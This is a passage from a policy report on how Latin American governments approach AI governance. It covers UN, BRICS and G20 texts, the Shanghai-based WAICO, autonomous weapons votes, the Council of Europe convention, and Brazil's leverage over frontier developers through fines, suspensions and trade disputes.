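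The next Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, could matter more because its co-chairs must also consult governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that starts in September 2027, when governments may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. The UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* names the co-chairs as the ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis, a Caribbean country of about 50,000 people.

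### What the region asked for in Geneva

Chile made the most specific proposals from the region. Its science minister, Ximena Lincolao, offered four, according to the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, an automatic transcript of the second afternoon:

- treat education as a lifelong process, with more emphasis on technical training;
- identify serious standards and certifications, such as those of the International Organization for Standardization and AI Verify, Singapore's testing toolkit;
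- set up a network of sandboxes in several countries, with common rules;
- promote open data.

The sandbox network is the most interesting of the four for model safety. A company that tested a product in Santiago could use the results in Montevideo, and small regulators could share the work of checking them. But Lincolao proposed it as a way to make experiments easier, and developers would lose nothing by staying out. She spent much of her speech presenting Chile as a place to invest, with renewable power, critical minerals and good connectivity. She also wanted regulation that gives impetus to development, which is how her government describes the replacement for Chile's AI bill.

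Other requests from the region were about capacity. At a side event on Latin America and the Caribbean, delegates from the Cayman Islands complained that AI companies were arriving before local people were trained for the jobs, according to G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 1*. Participants asked for monitoring, policy dialogue and training. Brazil belongs to a network for building AI skills, represented by Senegal, that supports the secretary-general's plan for a global AI fund. Some delegations on the second day's list did not get to speak because the session ran out of time.

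Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, made the clearest statement that afternoon about the dangers of advanced models. He said that AI had raced ahead of its governance over the previous year, and that the risks were growing in cybersecurity and would later grow in biology. On security in general, the American representative said that only voluntary cooperation with industry was agile enough to work. Chile's proposals were compatible with that view, since none of them would impose obligations on developers.

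### Brazil as chair of the G20 and BRICS

Brazil chaired the G20, a group of large economies, in 2024. In the declaration from the Rio de Janeiro summit that November, the leaders promised to promote responsible AI through rules that favour innovation and limit risks, and to give developing countries a larger part in international discussions. They also recognised the UN's role in AI cooperation, but did not require tests of AI models or set limits on them. President Javier Milei signed for Argentina but dissociated his government from several parts, including those he saw as restricting speech on social networks.

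The declaration had some effect in Brazil itself, where Senator Eduardo Gomes cited the G20 to defend the mention of "information integrity" in PL 2338.

Brazil had more freedom in BRICS because the United States and the EU are not members. The group began with Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa and has since added Indonesia, Iran and others. Milei turned down an invitation for Argentina in 2023, and BRICS (2025) lists Bolivia and Cuba among its partner countries. At the Rio summit on 6 July 2025, the leaders adopted a separate statement on AI. Lula said there that AI must not become "a tool of manipulation in the hands of millionaires", as D’Auria reports in *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*.

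In their statement, the BRICS leaders put the UN at the centre of AI governance and supported each country's right to write its own rules. They asked for access to AI technology and "critical components", which would include chips, and opposed technical standards that keep out smaller companies and developing economies. *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI* (Cardoso, 2025) leads with the call for open-source development. This call particularly suits China, whose companies lead in open-weight models.

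Several passages concern what AI companies do, and some of them resemble parts of Brazil's bill.

| Subject | What BRICS leaders called for | Nearest rule in PL 2338 |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Protection against unauthorised use, allowing for "fair remuneration" | Summary of protected works used; payment to owners |
| Bias | Independent audits | Regulators may audit high-risk systems |
| False content | Tools to flag disinformation quickly | Identifier of origin on AI-generated content |
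| Misuse | Design that helps to detect and prevent fraud and computer attacks | Measures to prevent banned uses |
| Environment | Less energy, water and waste | Limits on energy use and waste where a model poses systemic risk |
| Artificial general intelligence | Ethical research and responsible deployment | None; the duties on systemic risk come closest |

The row on misuse comes nearest to frontier safety, but the leaders did not propose a test of whether a design works. They wanted humans to keep "ultimate authority" over AI and mentioned long-term risks without naming any. They asked for prudence on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. They described an economic danger, that inequality and technological dependence would grow if a few actors controlled it. They did not mention biological weapons or a model that escapes human control,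 risks that Chile and Mexico had recognised in Seoul the year before.

Brazil chaired the negotiations, but BRICS negotiates in private, so it is hard to say who wrote which passage of the statement. Trivium China's *BRICS statement on global AI governance mirrors China’s initiative* (2025) cites the right of all countries to develop AI and the role of the UN as signs of China's influence. Brazil had the same aims, though, so the resemblance doesn't show that China wrote those passages. The language on paying copyright owners is more likely to be Brazilian, because seven months earlier Brazil's Senate had passed a bill that included a right to such payment. It is even harder to tell which members objected to what. The leaders encouraged open source only "in line with national policies and priorities", a qualification that would let a member with closed models sign, and they confined the whole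 statement to non-military uses.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Three weeks after the BRICS summit, China proposed a new international body for AI. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will be headquartered there. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela among the signatories, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones. It does not list Chile or Peru, although both sell more to China than to the United States. No Latin American government is known to have publicly refused to join, and a country can avoid offending either China or the United States by just not signing.

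The organisation's stated purpose is to promote cooperation and make AI beneficial, safe and fair, in keeping with the UN Charter, according to *Firman 29 países acuerdo sobre establecimiento de Organización Mundial de Cooperación* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. These aims give it no power over companies. China was the first to ratify, in November, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026), which also reports that Esther Dweck, Brazil's minister of public management, attended the signing. Brazil's president can ratify a treaty that places serious commitments on the country only after Congress approves it.

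Silva (2026), in *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out*, interprets Brazil's membership as a hedge between the United States and China. Brazil's plan to buy one computing machine from each side is consistent with this. Membership is harder to reconcile with what BRICS leaders agreed under Lula's chairmanship a year earlier, when they wanted to avoid duplicate efforts "at all costs" and put the UN at the centre. WAICO is independent of the UN, though its supporters can point out that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing. Membership also gives a government with few AI diplomats another body to staff.

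The practical value of membership for Brazil depends on what it brings from Chinese developers. DeepSeek and Alibaba already publish the weights of many of their models, so access to the models is not much of a benefit. Test results or early warning of a dangerous ability would be worth more, and China's government could press its companies to share them, but neither is among the organisation's announced functions. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) treats the Shanghai meeting as one sign of two separate camps, which would make it harder for warnings to pass between them.

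### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, from Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic, reports that a few countries, especially India, Russia and the United States, have resisted negotiating a ban.

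Costa Rica, which abolished its army in 1948, tried another route by hosting a regional conference in Belén, near San José, on 23 and 24 February 2023 with a local organisation, FUNPADEM. Governments, international institutions and NGOs took part, according to The Tico Times' *Latin America Warns of the Urgent Need for Autonomous Weapons Legislation* (2023). In the Belén Communiqué, the governments called for urgent negotiation of a binding treaty on autonomous weapons with both prohibitions and regulations. "We cannot wait any longer," Costa Rica's vice minister Christian Guillermet-Fernández told a separate meeting (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

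*Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty*, by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, counts 33 states behind the communiqué. According to the paper, the meeting mattered because it made political work outside the Geneva forum normal and brought in Caribbean states that have no seat there. Caribbean leaders issued their own declaration that September, and West African states did the same in April 2024.

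The campaign next moved to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Austria led the resolutions, and large majorities passed them.

| General Assembly vote | For | Against | Abstaining | States against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

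In its first resolution the Assembly asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views, in its second it arranged consultations in New York, and in its third it urged the Geneva group to finish the elements of a possible treaty. Support for the resolutions has barely changed since 2024, but the United States, which had allowed them, now opposes them. Argentina, whose government under Alberto Fernández had backed a treaty, abstained in the committee vote of November 2025. Guterres had asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026, but they had not done so by December of that year.

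Latin American governments could still press for a treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers. Supporters point to the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which states negotiated outside the Geneva forum after it failed to agree on a full ban. The region also has its own precedent in the Treaty of Tlatelolco, opened for signature in 1967, in which Latin American states banned nuclear weapons from their territory. The five recognised nuclear powers promised in a protocol not to use such weapons against them. A similar protocol on autonomous weapons would require less of the United States or Russia than giving up the weapons everywhere, but it would still need their consent. Compliance would also be harder to verify, because the difference between a supervised drone and an autonomous one may be a software setting.

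A weapons treaty would also affect frontier developers only indirectly, because it would bind armies and the governments that license arms exports. A company that supplied a model for choosing targets would lose customers in the countries that joined but could keep selling to those that had not.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The only AI treaty so far that deals directly with how systems affect people comes from the Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay joined the negotiations as non-members. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024, and the first signatories included the United States, Britain and the EU. Uruguay became the first Latin American country to sign, in September 2025.

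Parties to the convention must assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and give people a way to complain. Under Article 16 they must also require testing before first use "where appropriate". None of the UN, BRICS or G20 texts goes that far. But each government decides what is appropriate. It may also choose whether to apply the convention's duties to private companies or address their risks by other measures. The United States made this choice a condition of taking part. The convention excludes national defence and most research.

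If Uruguay ratified the convention, it would have to show the other parties how it handles these risks. It could meet this obligation with a law requiring developers to share their existing test results, or with guidance for ministries and a complaints procedure. The convention sets up a conference of the parties to monitor what governments do, but it does not create a court or provide for fines.

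### Whether any of these votes binds a developer

No vote in these bodies has bound a frontier developer. Assembly resolutions are recommendations to governments, except on internal matters such as the UN's budget. BRICS and G20 declarations are political promises, which leaders can drop without legal consequences. Treaties bind only the states that ratify them, so a company in California or Hangzhou has to change its conduct only when a national law requires it.

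There are two arguments for voting anyway. International wording gives national legislators something to copy or cite, as Gomes did with information integrity, and the UN panel's reports could help a regulator with no laboratory of its own. If the panel found that a type of model gives real help with cyberattacks, ANPD would have a respectable basis for asking a company what it had done about the danger. This would work only where the law lets a regulator ask. Brazil has such a law for personal data and a broad rule on dangerous products, while Colombia and Argentina have little law under which a regulator could use the finding.

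But few diplomats know AI, and those working in New York or Shanghai are not at home writing rules that developers would have to follow. Texts that every state can sign also tend to omit demands that companies would dislike. The New York consultations will test how far this holds. Any state could propose there that frontier developers share their existing safety documents with every government. The United States would probably object, and the proposal could then be dropped from a text that needs general agreement. Governments that supported it could still write the requirement into their own laws.

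## What leverage the region has over frontier developers

A vote at the United Nations or a regional declaration affects a frontier developer only if a national government turns it into a demand that has serious consequences for refusing. Brazil has made several such demands under its existing laws. Most other Latin American governments have made none, and a few have given away things they could have bargained with.

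### The five sources of leverage in practice

**Market access** gave Brazil leverage in 2024, when Meta, which was planning to launch an AI assistant there, changed how it used Brazilians' data for training. El Salvador also had this leverage when it agreed to put xAI's Grok in its public schools, but it is not known to have asked the company for test results or incident reports. A small state has the most bargaining power just before it signs such a contract.

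Penalties have worked when they threatened a company's service, as when Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X in 2024. The court could order internet providers in Brazil to cut off access and did not need X's cooperation. Fines alone have achieved less, and the daily fine that ANPD, the data protection authority, threatened against Meta was tiny. The electoral court's rule on chatbots set no specific penalty, and chatbots still gave voting advice.

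**Physical resources** have given the region some influence over the design of data centres but not over AI models. Chileans' objections made Google redesign the cooling of a planned data centre, but the country's copper and lithium give it little leverage over AI companies.

Brazil's rare earths, metals used in electronics and weapons, may give it more leverage in a negotiation because the US government already wants them. Brazil has about 11 million tonnes, or 14 per cent of known world reserves, as León (2026) reports in *Governo avalia que novo tarifaço dos EUA busca proteger big techs*. China has 58 per cent and the United States about 2.5 per cent. Brazil could ask the United States to tolerate its AI rules as part of a minerals deal, but this would put only indirect pressure on developers. Reserves also take years to mine and refine.

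**Votes and coalitions** have let Latin American states shape institutions that states control, such as the UN's scientific panel on AI, which Costa Rica helped to create. No vote has made a developer do anything, and Argentina soon departed from the promise made in Cartagena to seek common positions. The region came closest to a collective demand on a developer in 2023, when the Ibero-American network of data protection authorities opened an inquiry into ChatGPT, but the network cannot impose fines.

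**Technical knowledge** gave ANPD leverage when its staff tested Grok, because the agency could follow the tests with a binding order. The published tests of what models know about Latin America have not given governments similar leverage over developers.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) examined the rules on general-purpose AI in jurisdictions that have no frontier developer. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate models there have the legal power to act on what they find. The AI safety institute proposed for Brazil would also lack this power, so its findings would matter only if ANPD acted on them.

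### The arithmetic of refusal

A developer that receives a demand can comply, refuse and stay, or leave the country. Refusing is cheaper than complying when

*p* × *F* + *q* × *L* < *C*

where *C* is the yearly cost of complying, *F* is the fine, *p* is the chance that the regulator imposes it, *L* is the profit the developer would lose in a suspension, and *q* is the chance of a suspension. Leaving makes sense only if complying costs more than all the profit the developer makes in the country, or if it fears that other countries will copy the demand.

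Article 50 of the Senate text of Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338, limits the fine for each violation to R$50 million or 2 per cent of revenue, whichever is lower. Covington's *Key Vote Expected on Brazil's Artificial Intelligence Legal Framework* (2024) and Brownpipe's *Senado aprova marco regulatório para inteligência artificial no Brasil* both give the two figures without specifying which prevails.

The EU's maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is at least €15 million, or about R$91 million at the exchange rates shown in Santos's *Brazil Sees Big Tech Motive in US Jet Tariff* (2026). Even the smallest developer in Europe therefore faces a maximum nearly twice as high as the largest would face in Brazil.

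Developers rarely publish their revenue or users by country. CCIA (2026), the American technology trade association, puts digitally delivered services exports to Brazil at around US$12 billion in 2023, but that covers every kind of service. The following example therefore rests on assumptions:

- The developer has 50 million users in Brazil, and 4 per cent of them pay R$100 a month. Its Brazilian revenue is R$2.4 billion a year, or about US$430 million.
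- It keeps 30 per cent of that after its costs, a profit of R$720 million.
- Its world turnover is US$20 billion.
- Complying with the bill's duties on testing and documentation costs R$20 million a year. The largest developers already do similar work for the EU and California, so this is probably generous.

The table shows the most that different laws could cost this developer. It includes Brazil's digital markets bill, a competition measure aimed at the largest technology groups. The bill would allow fines of 0.1 to 20 per cent of revenue in the relevant line of business, according to CSIS's *Unpacking Brazil’s Latest Effort to Regulate Digital Markets*.

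| Law | Maximum fine | For the example developer |
|---|---|---|
| PL 2338 | 2% of Brazilian revenue, up to R$50 million per violation | R$48 million |
| Marco Civil (Brazil's internet law) | 10% of Brazilian revenue | R$240 million |
| Digital markets bill | 20% of revenue in the line of business | R$480 million, if all its Brazilian revenue counts |
| EU AI Act | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | About R$3.3 billion |

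The fine in PL 2338 is R$48 million, about a week of the developer's Brazilian revenue. Compliance would cost R$20 million, so a developer that was certain to be caught would comply. If it put the chance of being caught at one in four, the expected fine would be R$12 million, and refusing to comply would be cheaper.

A suspension as long as X's, 39 days, would cost the developer about R$77 million in profit, and more if its subscribers moved permanently to a rival. Even a 15 per cent chance of such a suspension adds almost R$12 million to the expected cost of refusing, which makes compliance cheaper. ANPD therefore needs a credible threat of suspension more than a higher fine.

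The fine is weakest against companies that earn little in Brazil. If a company's Brazilian revenue is below R$1 billion, the maximum fine for one violation is less than the assumed cost of complying. A company that offers a free app and has no Brazilian sales could hardly be fined at all.

If the copyright payments to authors and publishers under Article 65 came to 5 per cent of Brazilian revenue, they would cost the developer R$120 million a year. It might then prefer to risk a fine, although copyright owners could still sue. PL 2338's penalties are therefore better suited to enforcing paperwork requirements than copyright payments.

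A developer that left Brazil to avoid R$20 million of testing paperwork would give up R$720 million a year, so a threat to leave over it deserves little weight. Withholding a single feature would cost less and is a more believable threat. Meta withheld its generative AI tools in July 2024 while it was negotiating with ANPD.

A developer would earn less in a smaller country. With the same revenue per person, it would make a profit of about R$69 million from Chile's 20 million people. El Salvador's 6 million would bring in R$21 million, barely enough to cover the cost of documents prepared specially for that country. Small countries can ask for copies of documents that a developer has already written for someone else, but they cannot expect it to make much only for them.

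Governments can also make refusal more expensive by offering a benefit that a developer would lose by refusing. CCIA, an industry lobby group that wants lower taxes on data centres, estimates that taxes make them nearly 30 per cent more expensive to build in Brazil (*Tax-Related Barriers to Digital Infrastructure Investments in Brazil*, 2026). If so, full relief on a project that would cost US$1 billion without the taxes would be worth close to US$300 million, more than thirty times the maximum fine in PL 2338. Brazil has kept its data centre incentive out of the AI bill, so a company could receive the tax relief without accepting any duties for its models.

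### The American trade investigation of Brazil

A developer's home government can retaliate against regulation with trade measures. On 15 July 2025 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) opened an investigation of Brazil under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the United States to impose tariffs in response to foreign practices it considers unreasonable. The investigation covered digital trade and electronic payments, along with non-technology matters such as ethanol and illegal deforestation.

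President Donald Trump also imposed a 50 per cent tariff on many Brazilian goods that year, 40 points of it as punishment for the prosecution of Brazil's former president, Jair Bolsonaro. The US Supreme Court struck down those duties in February 2026, according to The Star's *Trump administration proposes 25% tariff to punish Brazil over trade practices* (2026), but the Section 301 investigation, which had a separate legal basis, continued.

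USTR decided on 1 June 2026 that Brazil's practices were unreasonable. Its findings on digital trade covered court orders against American social media companies, including secret orders to remove content, according to GHY's *USTR Finds Brazil Trade Practices Actionable Under Section 301*. The Government of Brazil (2026) asked USTR in a formal reply to refrain from unilateral measures, but USTR imposed a 25 per cent tariff on certain Brazilian goods on 15 July. In the announcement, USTR (2026) accused Brazil of "punishing U.S. technology companies for refusing to censor political speech".

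The July tariff excluded beef, orange juice, aircraft and energy products, among other goods, according to USTR. In late November USTR proposed a further 10 per cent duty on finished aircraft and sugar. The public can comment until 30 December, Santos reports, so Brazil does not yet know whether the new duties will take effect.

León reports that Brazil's government sees the November proposal partly as an attempt to deter it from regulating large technology companies and partly as pressure for a deal on minerals. That interpretation suits the government, which would rather be seen defending its laws than losing a trade dispute. Its official statement also mentions Pix, the central bank's instant payment system, and Brazil's preferential trade agreements with other countries. Rafael Ioris, a professor at the University of Denver, told León that it is typical of Trump to threaten to break off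 talks unless the other side concedes more.

The industry has complained about AI law, but USTR's findings did not include it. CCIA criticised PL 2338 in its 2025 submission to the investigation, according to Global Voices' *A report shows that Trump’s move to investigate Brazil follows Big Tech’s* (2025). In its comments of 1 July 2026, CCIA (2026) listed "burdensome AI regulation" among the barriers that USTR's decision had not addressed, and urged USTR to keep working on them. If Brazil's Congress passes PL 2338, American companies could make the law their next complaint.

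There is little sign so far that US pressure has changed Brazil's rules. During the investigation, Brazilian authorities ordered changes to Grok, issued two decrees on internet companies and planned a check of seven chatbots. The Chamber's president postponed the vote on the AI bill eight days after USTR's decision, but the vote had already been delayed once.

The digital markets bill is a clearer test because it would cost American companies more and Washington has attacked it directly. Members of the US Congress called measures of this type "blatantly discriminatory" in a letter that Rep. Adrian Smith's office published as *Smith Leads Effort to Address Brazil's Discriminatory Digital Regulations* (2026). In late November, Brazilian deputies still expected to vote on the bill before the end of the year.

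Brazil can hold out for now. Its exports grew by 13.3 per cent between January and November 2026 despite the American tariffs, according to trade ministry figures that León quotes. But tariffs can have an effect without damaging the whole economy. Aircraft makers and sugar producers would lose money in a dispute over technology rules that bring them no benefit, which gives them a reason to lobby their government for concessions.

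### Trade agreements and dependence on American technology

Other governments have accepted limits in advance. Argentina promised Washington not to discriminate against American digital services, and El Salvador and Guatemala made similar promises in their own frameworks with the United States. The United States and Argentina then negotiated an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade and Investment, which Thompson Hine's *USTR Releases President Trump's 2026 Trade Policy Agenda and 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists among USTR's activities. Mexico is bound by the older and more precise source-code clause in its agreement with the United States and Canada.

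USTR (2026) maintains that such agreements are removing long-standing trade barriers. In *Trump's Updated "Special Book"*, St. Louis (2026), who works for the American campaign group Public Citizen, describes them as the product of bullying, because Trump obtained them by threatening tariffs that the Supreme Court has since ruled illegal. Both descriptions can be accurate. The promises remain although the original threat has lost its legal basis, and Section 301 gives Washington another way to threaten tariffs.

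A government that has promised not to discriminate against American companies can still regulate them under the same rules as foreign ones. But nearly all models above a threshold such as 10^26 training operations are American, so Washington could call a law limited to those models discriminatory in effect, even if the law formally treated every company equally. A government could reduce this risk by accepting the documents that developers already publish under California's SB 53, because American officials would find it hard to call a request for the same documents a trade barrier.

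Conceding on digital rules does not guarantee better treatment. AS/COA's *How Do New Section 301 Tariffs Impact Latin America?* reports that separate US tariffs, which followed investigations into forced labour, hit 19 countries in the Americas.

Dependence on foreign technology may limit Latin American governments more than tariffs do. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of export controls and cybersecurity. The 50 top-ranked foundation models all come from these two countries. Almost every other state uses frontier models through programming interfaces and cloud services, which a supplier or its government can switch off.

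Dependence on frontier developers weakens a state's threat to suspend one, because suspension would also hurt its own hospitals, banks and ministries. *Sovereign by necessity?* also warns that a state could lose access to the best models for its defence while attackers kept models nearly as strong. A Brazilian minister deciding whether to confront OpenAI has to consider who would help protect Brazilian networks afterwards. Buying from several suppliers reduces this risk, and Brazil's plan to split its new computers between American and Chinese technology follows the same logic.

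### How open-weight models weaken market access

Blocking an app does not stop people from running copies of an open-weight model. If ANPD suspended DeepSeek's app in Brazil, DeepSeek would lose its direct contact with Brazilians, but a start-up in Recife could still offer the company's open models from its own servers, and a user in Manaus could still download a smaller version.

A national ban on these copies would not hurt a developer that earns nothing from them. In the calculation above, the fine and the profit lost in a suspension would both be close to zero. Meta is an exception among companies that have released open models, because it has a large advertising business in Brazil that a regulator can penalize.

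Open models also weaken rules aimed at closed ones. If Brazil required safety tests from companies that sell access to their models and the companies withdrew, some customers would move to open models. Users can remove those models' safeguards by training them further, so the rule could leave Brazilians with less protection than before. PL 2338 addresses this by applying its systemic-risk duties to both open and closed models, but they would be much harder to enforce against a company in Hangzhou with no Brazilian sales.

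One way open models help the state is by giving it a substitute for closed ones. A ministry that can move its complaints service to a downloaded model loses less when a closed developer leaves, so it can negotiate more firmly. Open models are good enough for sorting letters but less adequate for defending a power grid, where the best open models' lag of a few months behind the best closed ones may matter.

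A regulator can act against whoever runs a copy of a model, but a business that did not train the model can only test it from the outside.

### Whether middle powers can bind developers

Writers on AI governance call states in this position middle powers. Schwab and colleagues define them as jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but whose markets, regional influence or rules still affect how people use the models. Their map covers twenty of them, including the EU, as of 30 July 2026. Only 22 per cent of the provisions they recorded are in binding law, and, leaving aside the EU, none of the others legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

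One proposal is to copy the EU's rules, so that developers can reuse the work they do to comply in Europe. Brazil's bill and Chile's 2024 bill both borrow from the EU's law. Researchers disagree about how far European rules spread without other countries copying them. Schwab and colleagues summarise an argument by Christoph (2026) that developers can easily limit compliance to Europe, because they can sell the same model everywhere and give the full documents only to European customers. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that making a different version for each market would cost too much.

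Both can be right, in which case Latin Americans already benefit from the safety work that European rules require, and they need laws of their own mainly to obtain the documents and incident reports. This is a small demand, since the documents already exist. Copying the whole European system is more burdensome. A lawyer writing in FIEMG's study of the Brazilian bill objects that its risk categories come from European regulation and do not fit Brazilian liability law, which already has strict liability for dangerous activities and defective products. This objection applies far more to banks and factories than to the few articles on general-purpose models.

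Another proposal is to **pool markets**. On the assumptions used for Brazil, the region's 650 million people would give the example developer a profit of about R$2.2 billion a year, three times what it would lose by leaving only Brazil. Reducing paperwork matters just as much. If twenty countries each required their own set of documents at R$20 million, the developer would pay R$400 million, whereas a single shared request would cost it little more than R$20 million.

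The region's record on joint action is poor, as its declarations show. Researchers at Chatham House expect meaningful global coordination only after a cross-border AI crisis, and then only where it can build on existing institutions. In Latin America, the best institution to build on is the data protection network, because its members already share standards and have investigated ChatGPT together. Argentina's absence would matter less than it does in a treaty, because a rule that applies wherever a model's users are would still protect Peruvians if Argentina refused to adopt it.

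Governments can also **bargain over access** by attaching conditions to something a company wants. Brazil's electoral court obtained long compliance plans from OpenAI and X this way in 2026, although the companies assessed themselves. El Salvador missed this opportunity with its schools, as did Argentina with its 30-year tax guarantees. Public contracts are the easiest place to attach such conditions, because they need no new law and Mexico's trade commitments on source code do not apply to them. A ministry could require a supplier to hand over its existing safety tests and to report serious incidents within a fixed number of days.

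Anton Leicht, a sceptic whose case Schwab and colleagues set out at length, argues that middle powers misjudge what they can achieve. He says that the EU's AI Act has faltered through delays, that enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile, and that the United States will not let foreign rules bind its companies' development of AI. He also argues that European technology laws once spread because politicians elsewhere mostly ignored them, but that those politicians now follow them closely. Leicht concludes that middle powers should concentrate on how people and companies use AI, and that trying to constrain its development has become counterproductive.

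Most of the region's experience supports Leicht's advice. Brazil's authorities changed what images Grok would generate, and the electoral court made companies explain how their chatbots handle politics, but these measures concern the use of finished models. Still, the claim that only a host state can bind a developer is too strong. Pending a final decision, ANPD made Meta exclude data from children's accounts from its training, which is part of development. Any state that can give orders to its own internet providers can also suspend a service.

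Schwab and colleagues do not think the published evidence can yet settle the argument, and they argue that states can close many gaps in their own laws without waiting for an international agreement. No Latin American government has properly tested the question, because none has had a law requiring developers to evaluate models for dangerous abilities. Brazil could probably obtain existing test results by demanding them, because a developer that refused would risk losing far more money than it would spend on complying.

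Brazil would have less leverage if it demanded that a developer delay a release or retrain a model. The example developer earns only about 2 per cent of its world revenue in Brazil, so it would rather withhold the model from Brazilians than hold it back everywhere.

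## How the region's priorities differ from those of the great powers

In late 2026 the United States was campaigning against new AI rules, China was building an international AI organisation in Shanghai, and the EU was delaying part of its AI law. Latin American governments worry more about rights, creators' pay and dependence on foreign technology than about the dangerous abilities of frontier models. They also disagree with one another, most visibly over whether to side with Washington or Beijing.

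### What Washington, Beijing and Brussels want

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Washington on 24 September 2026. Trump had posted beforehand that he wanted to keep it "exactly where it is", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Xi said their countries had a responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control". He also told Trump that they could jointly prevent misuse and abuse of the technology, according to the Chinese account that Stan (2026) cites in *‘Always under human control’*.

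The United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and to open a channel for reporting incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), set November as the deadline for the next exchange. It does not define an incident, as Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The channel connects only Washington and Beijing, so if an American or Chinese AI agent attacked a bank in Lima, the bank would have to get its warning some other way.

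Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, insisted that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Brazil's Senado Notícias reported that the two presidents had ruled out AI regulation. Its account is fair on binding rules but leaves out the dialogue and the incident channel.

American policy at home follows the same line. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, developers may voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and the order rules out any licensing system. A security memorandum issued three days later orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products, according to Brookings. Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026) reported that American officials pressed other G20 members on 1 September to avoid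 creating new AI rules. They also planned to argue against new oversight bodies before the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026).

China presents itself as a partner that can help poorer countries build their own AI, mainly through WAICO, the new organisation in Shanghai. Experts at a Brookings discussion in July thought WAICO was mostly for show, and that Chinese companies had helped other countries more by releasing open models than China's diplomats had through their promises. They also noted that Chinese AI law covers misuse, malfunction and systemic risk, the same categories that international safety reports use.

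The EU still has the strictest law of the three. In the summer of 2026 it postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, but it kept the duties for general-purpose models. Latin American legislators, by contrast, have mostly borrowed the high-risk rules and left out or weakened those for frontier developers.

### What Latin American governments put first

The Brazilian Chamber's hearings on PL 2338 give the most detailed picture of what one Latin American legislature discusses. *Audiências Públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça, 2025) covers all twelve hearings, summarises the speeches and sorts the speakers by sector. Eleven of the hearings had outside speakers.

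| Subject | Hearings | Sector with the most speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of AI and models of regulation | 2 | Companies, level with civil society in the first |
| Fundamental rights | 1 | Companies, civil society and academics, equally |
| Governance | 1 | Government |
| Competitiveness | 1 | Companies |
| Infrastructure, funding and sandboxes | 2 | Companies in the first, academics in the second |
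| Generative AI and copyright | 2 | Civil society |
| Public services and critical infrastructure | 2 | Government |

Rodrigues and colleagues found that six topics dominated the hearings: the balance between innovation and regulation, data centres and other infrastructure, fundamental rights, copyright, digital sovereignty and governance. None of the hearings was about catastrophic risk or the testing of frontier models. Speakers came closest to frontier safety when they proposed separate rules for foundation models and for the systems built on them, which they compared to regulating an engine and a car.

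On average, companies supplied 33.1 per cent of the speakers at a hearing, government 27.7 per cent and civil society 21.6 per cent. The study reports 15 per cent for the technical and scientific community, but its figures for individual hearings average 17.6 per cent, which makes the four shares add up to 100. The committee chose the subjects and the guests, so the list reflects the committee's priorities more than the public's. A summary by theme could also leave out a passing remark about losing control of AI.

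Jobs are often listed among the region's main concerns, but they had no hearing of their own and are not among the six dominant topics. This is surprising, since the International Labour Organization and the World Bank estimated in 2024 that generative AI could affect 26 to 38 per cent of jobs in Latin America and the Caribbean, though it could fully automate only 2 to 5 per cent. They also found that poor digital access would keep millions of workers from using AI to become more productive, which helps to explain why governments talk so much about infrastructure.

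Other texts show similar priorities. In their declarations, the regional ministers address ethics, skills and disinformation and do not ask for tests of advanced models. Two further AI bills in Brazil's Congress, listed by Senado Notícias, would provide for the use of AI to monitor men who attack women and set rules for AI in the public sector.

Latin American governments are not unusual in this respect. The organisers of the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026 received more than 1,500 written submissions before the event. According to Brookings, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The ranking covers governments from every region, so it does not show how much Latin American governments contributed to it. But it suggests that a ministry's priorities can differ from those of researchers and campaigners in its own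 country.

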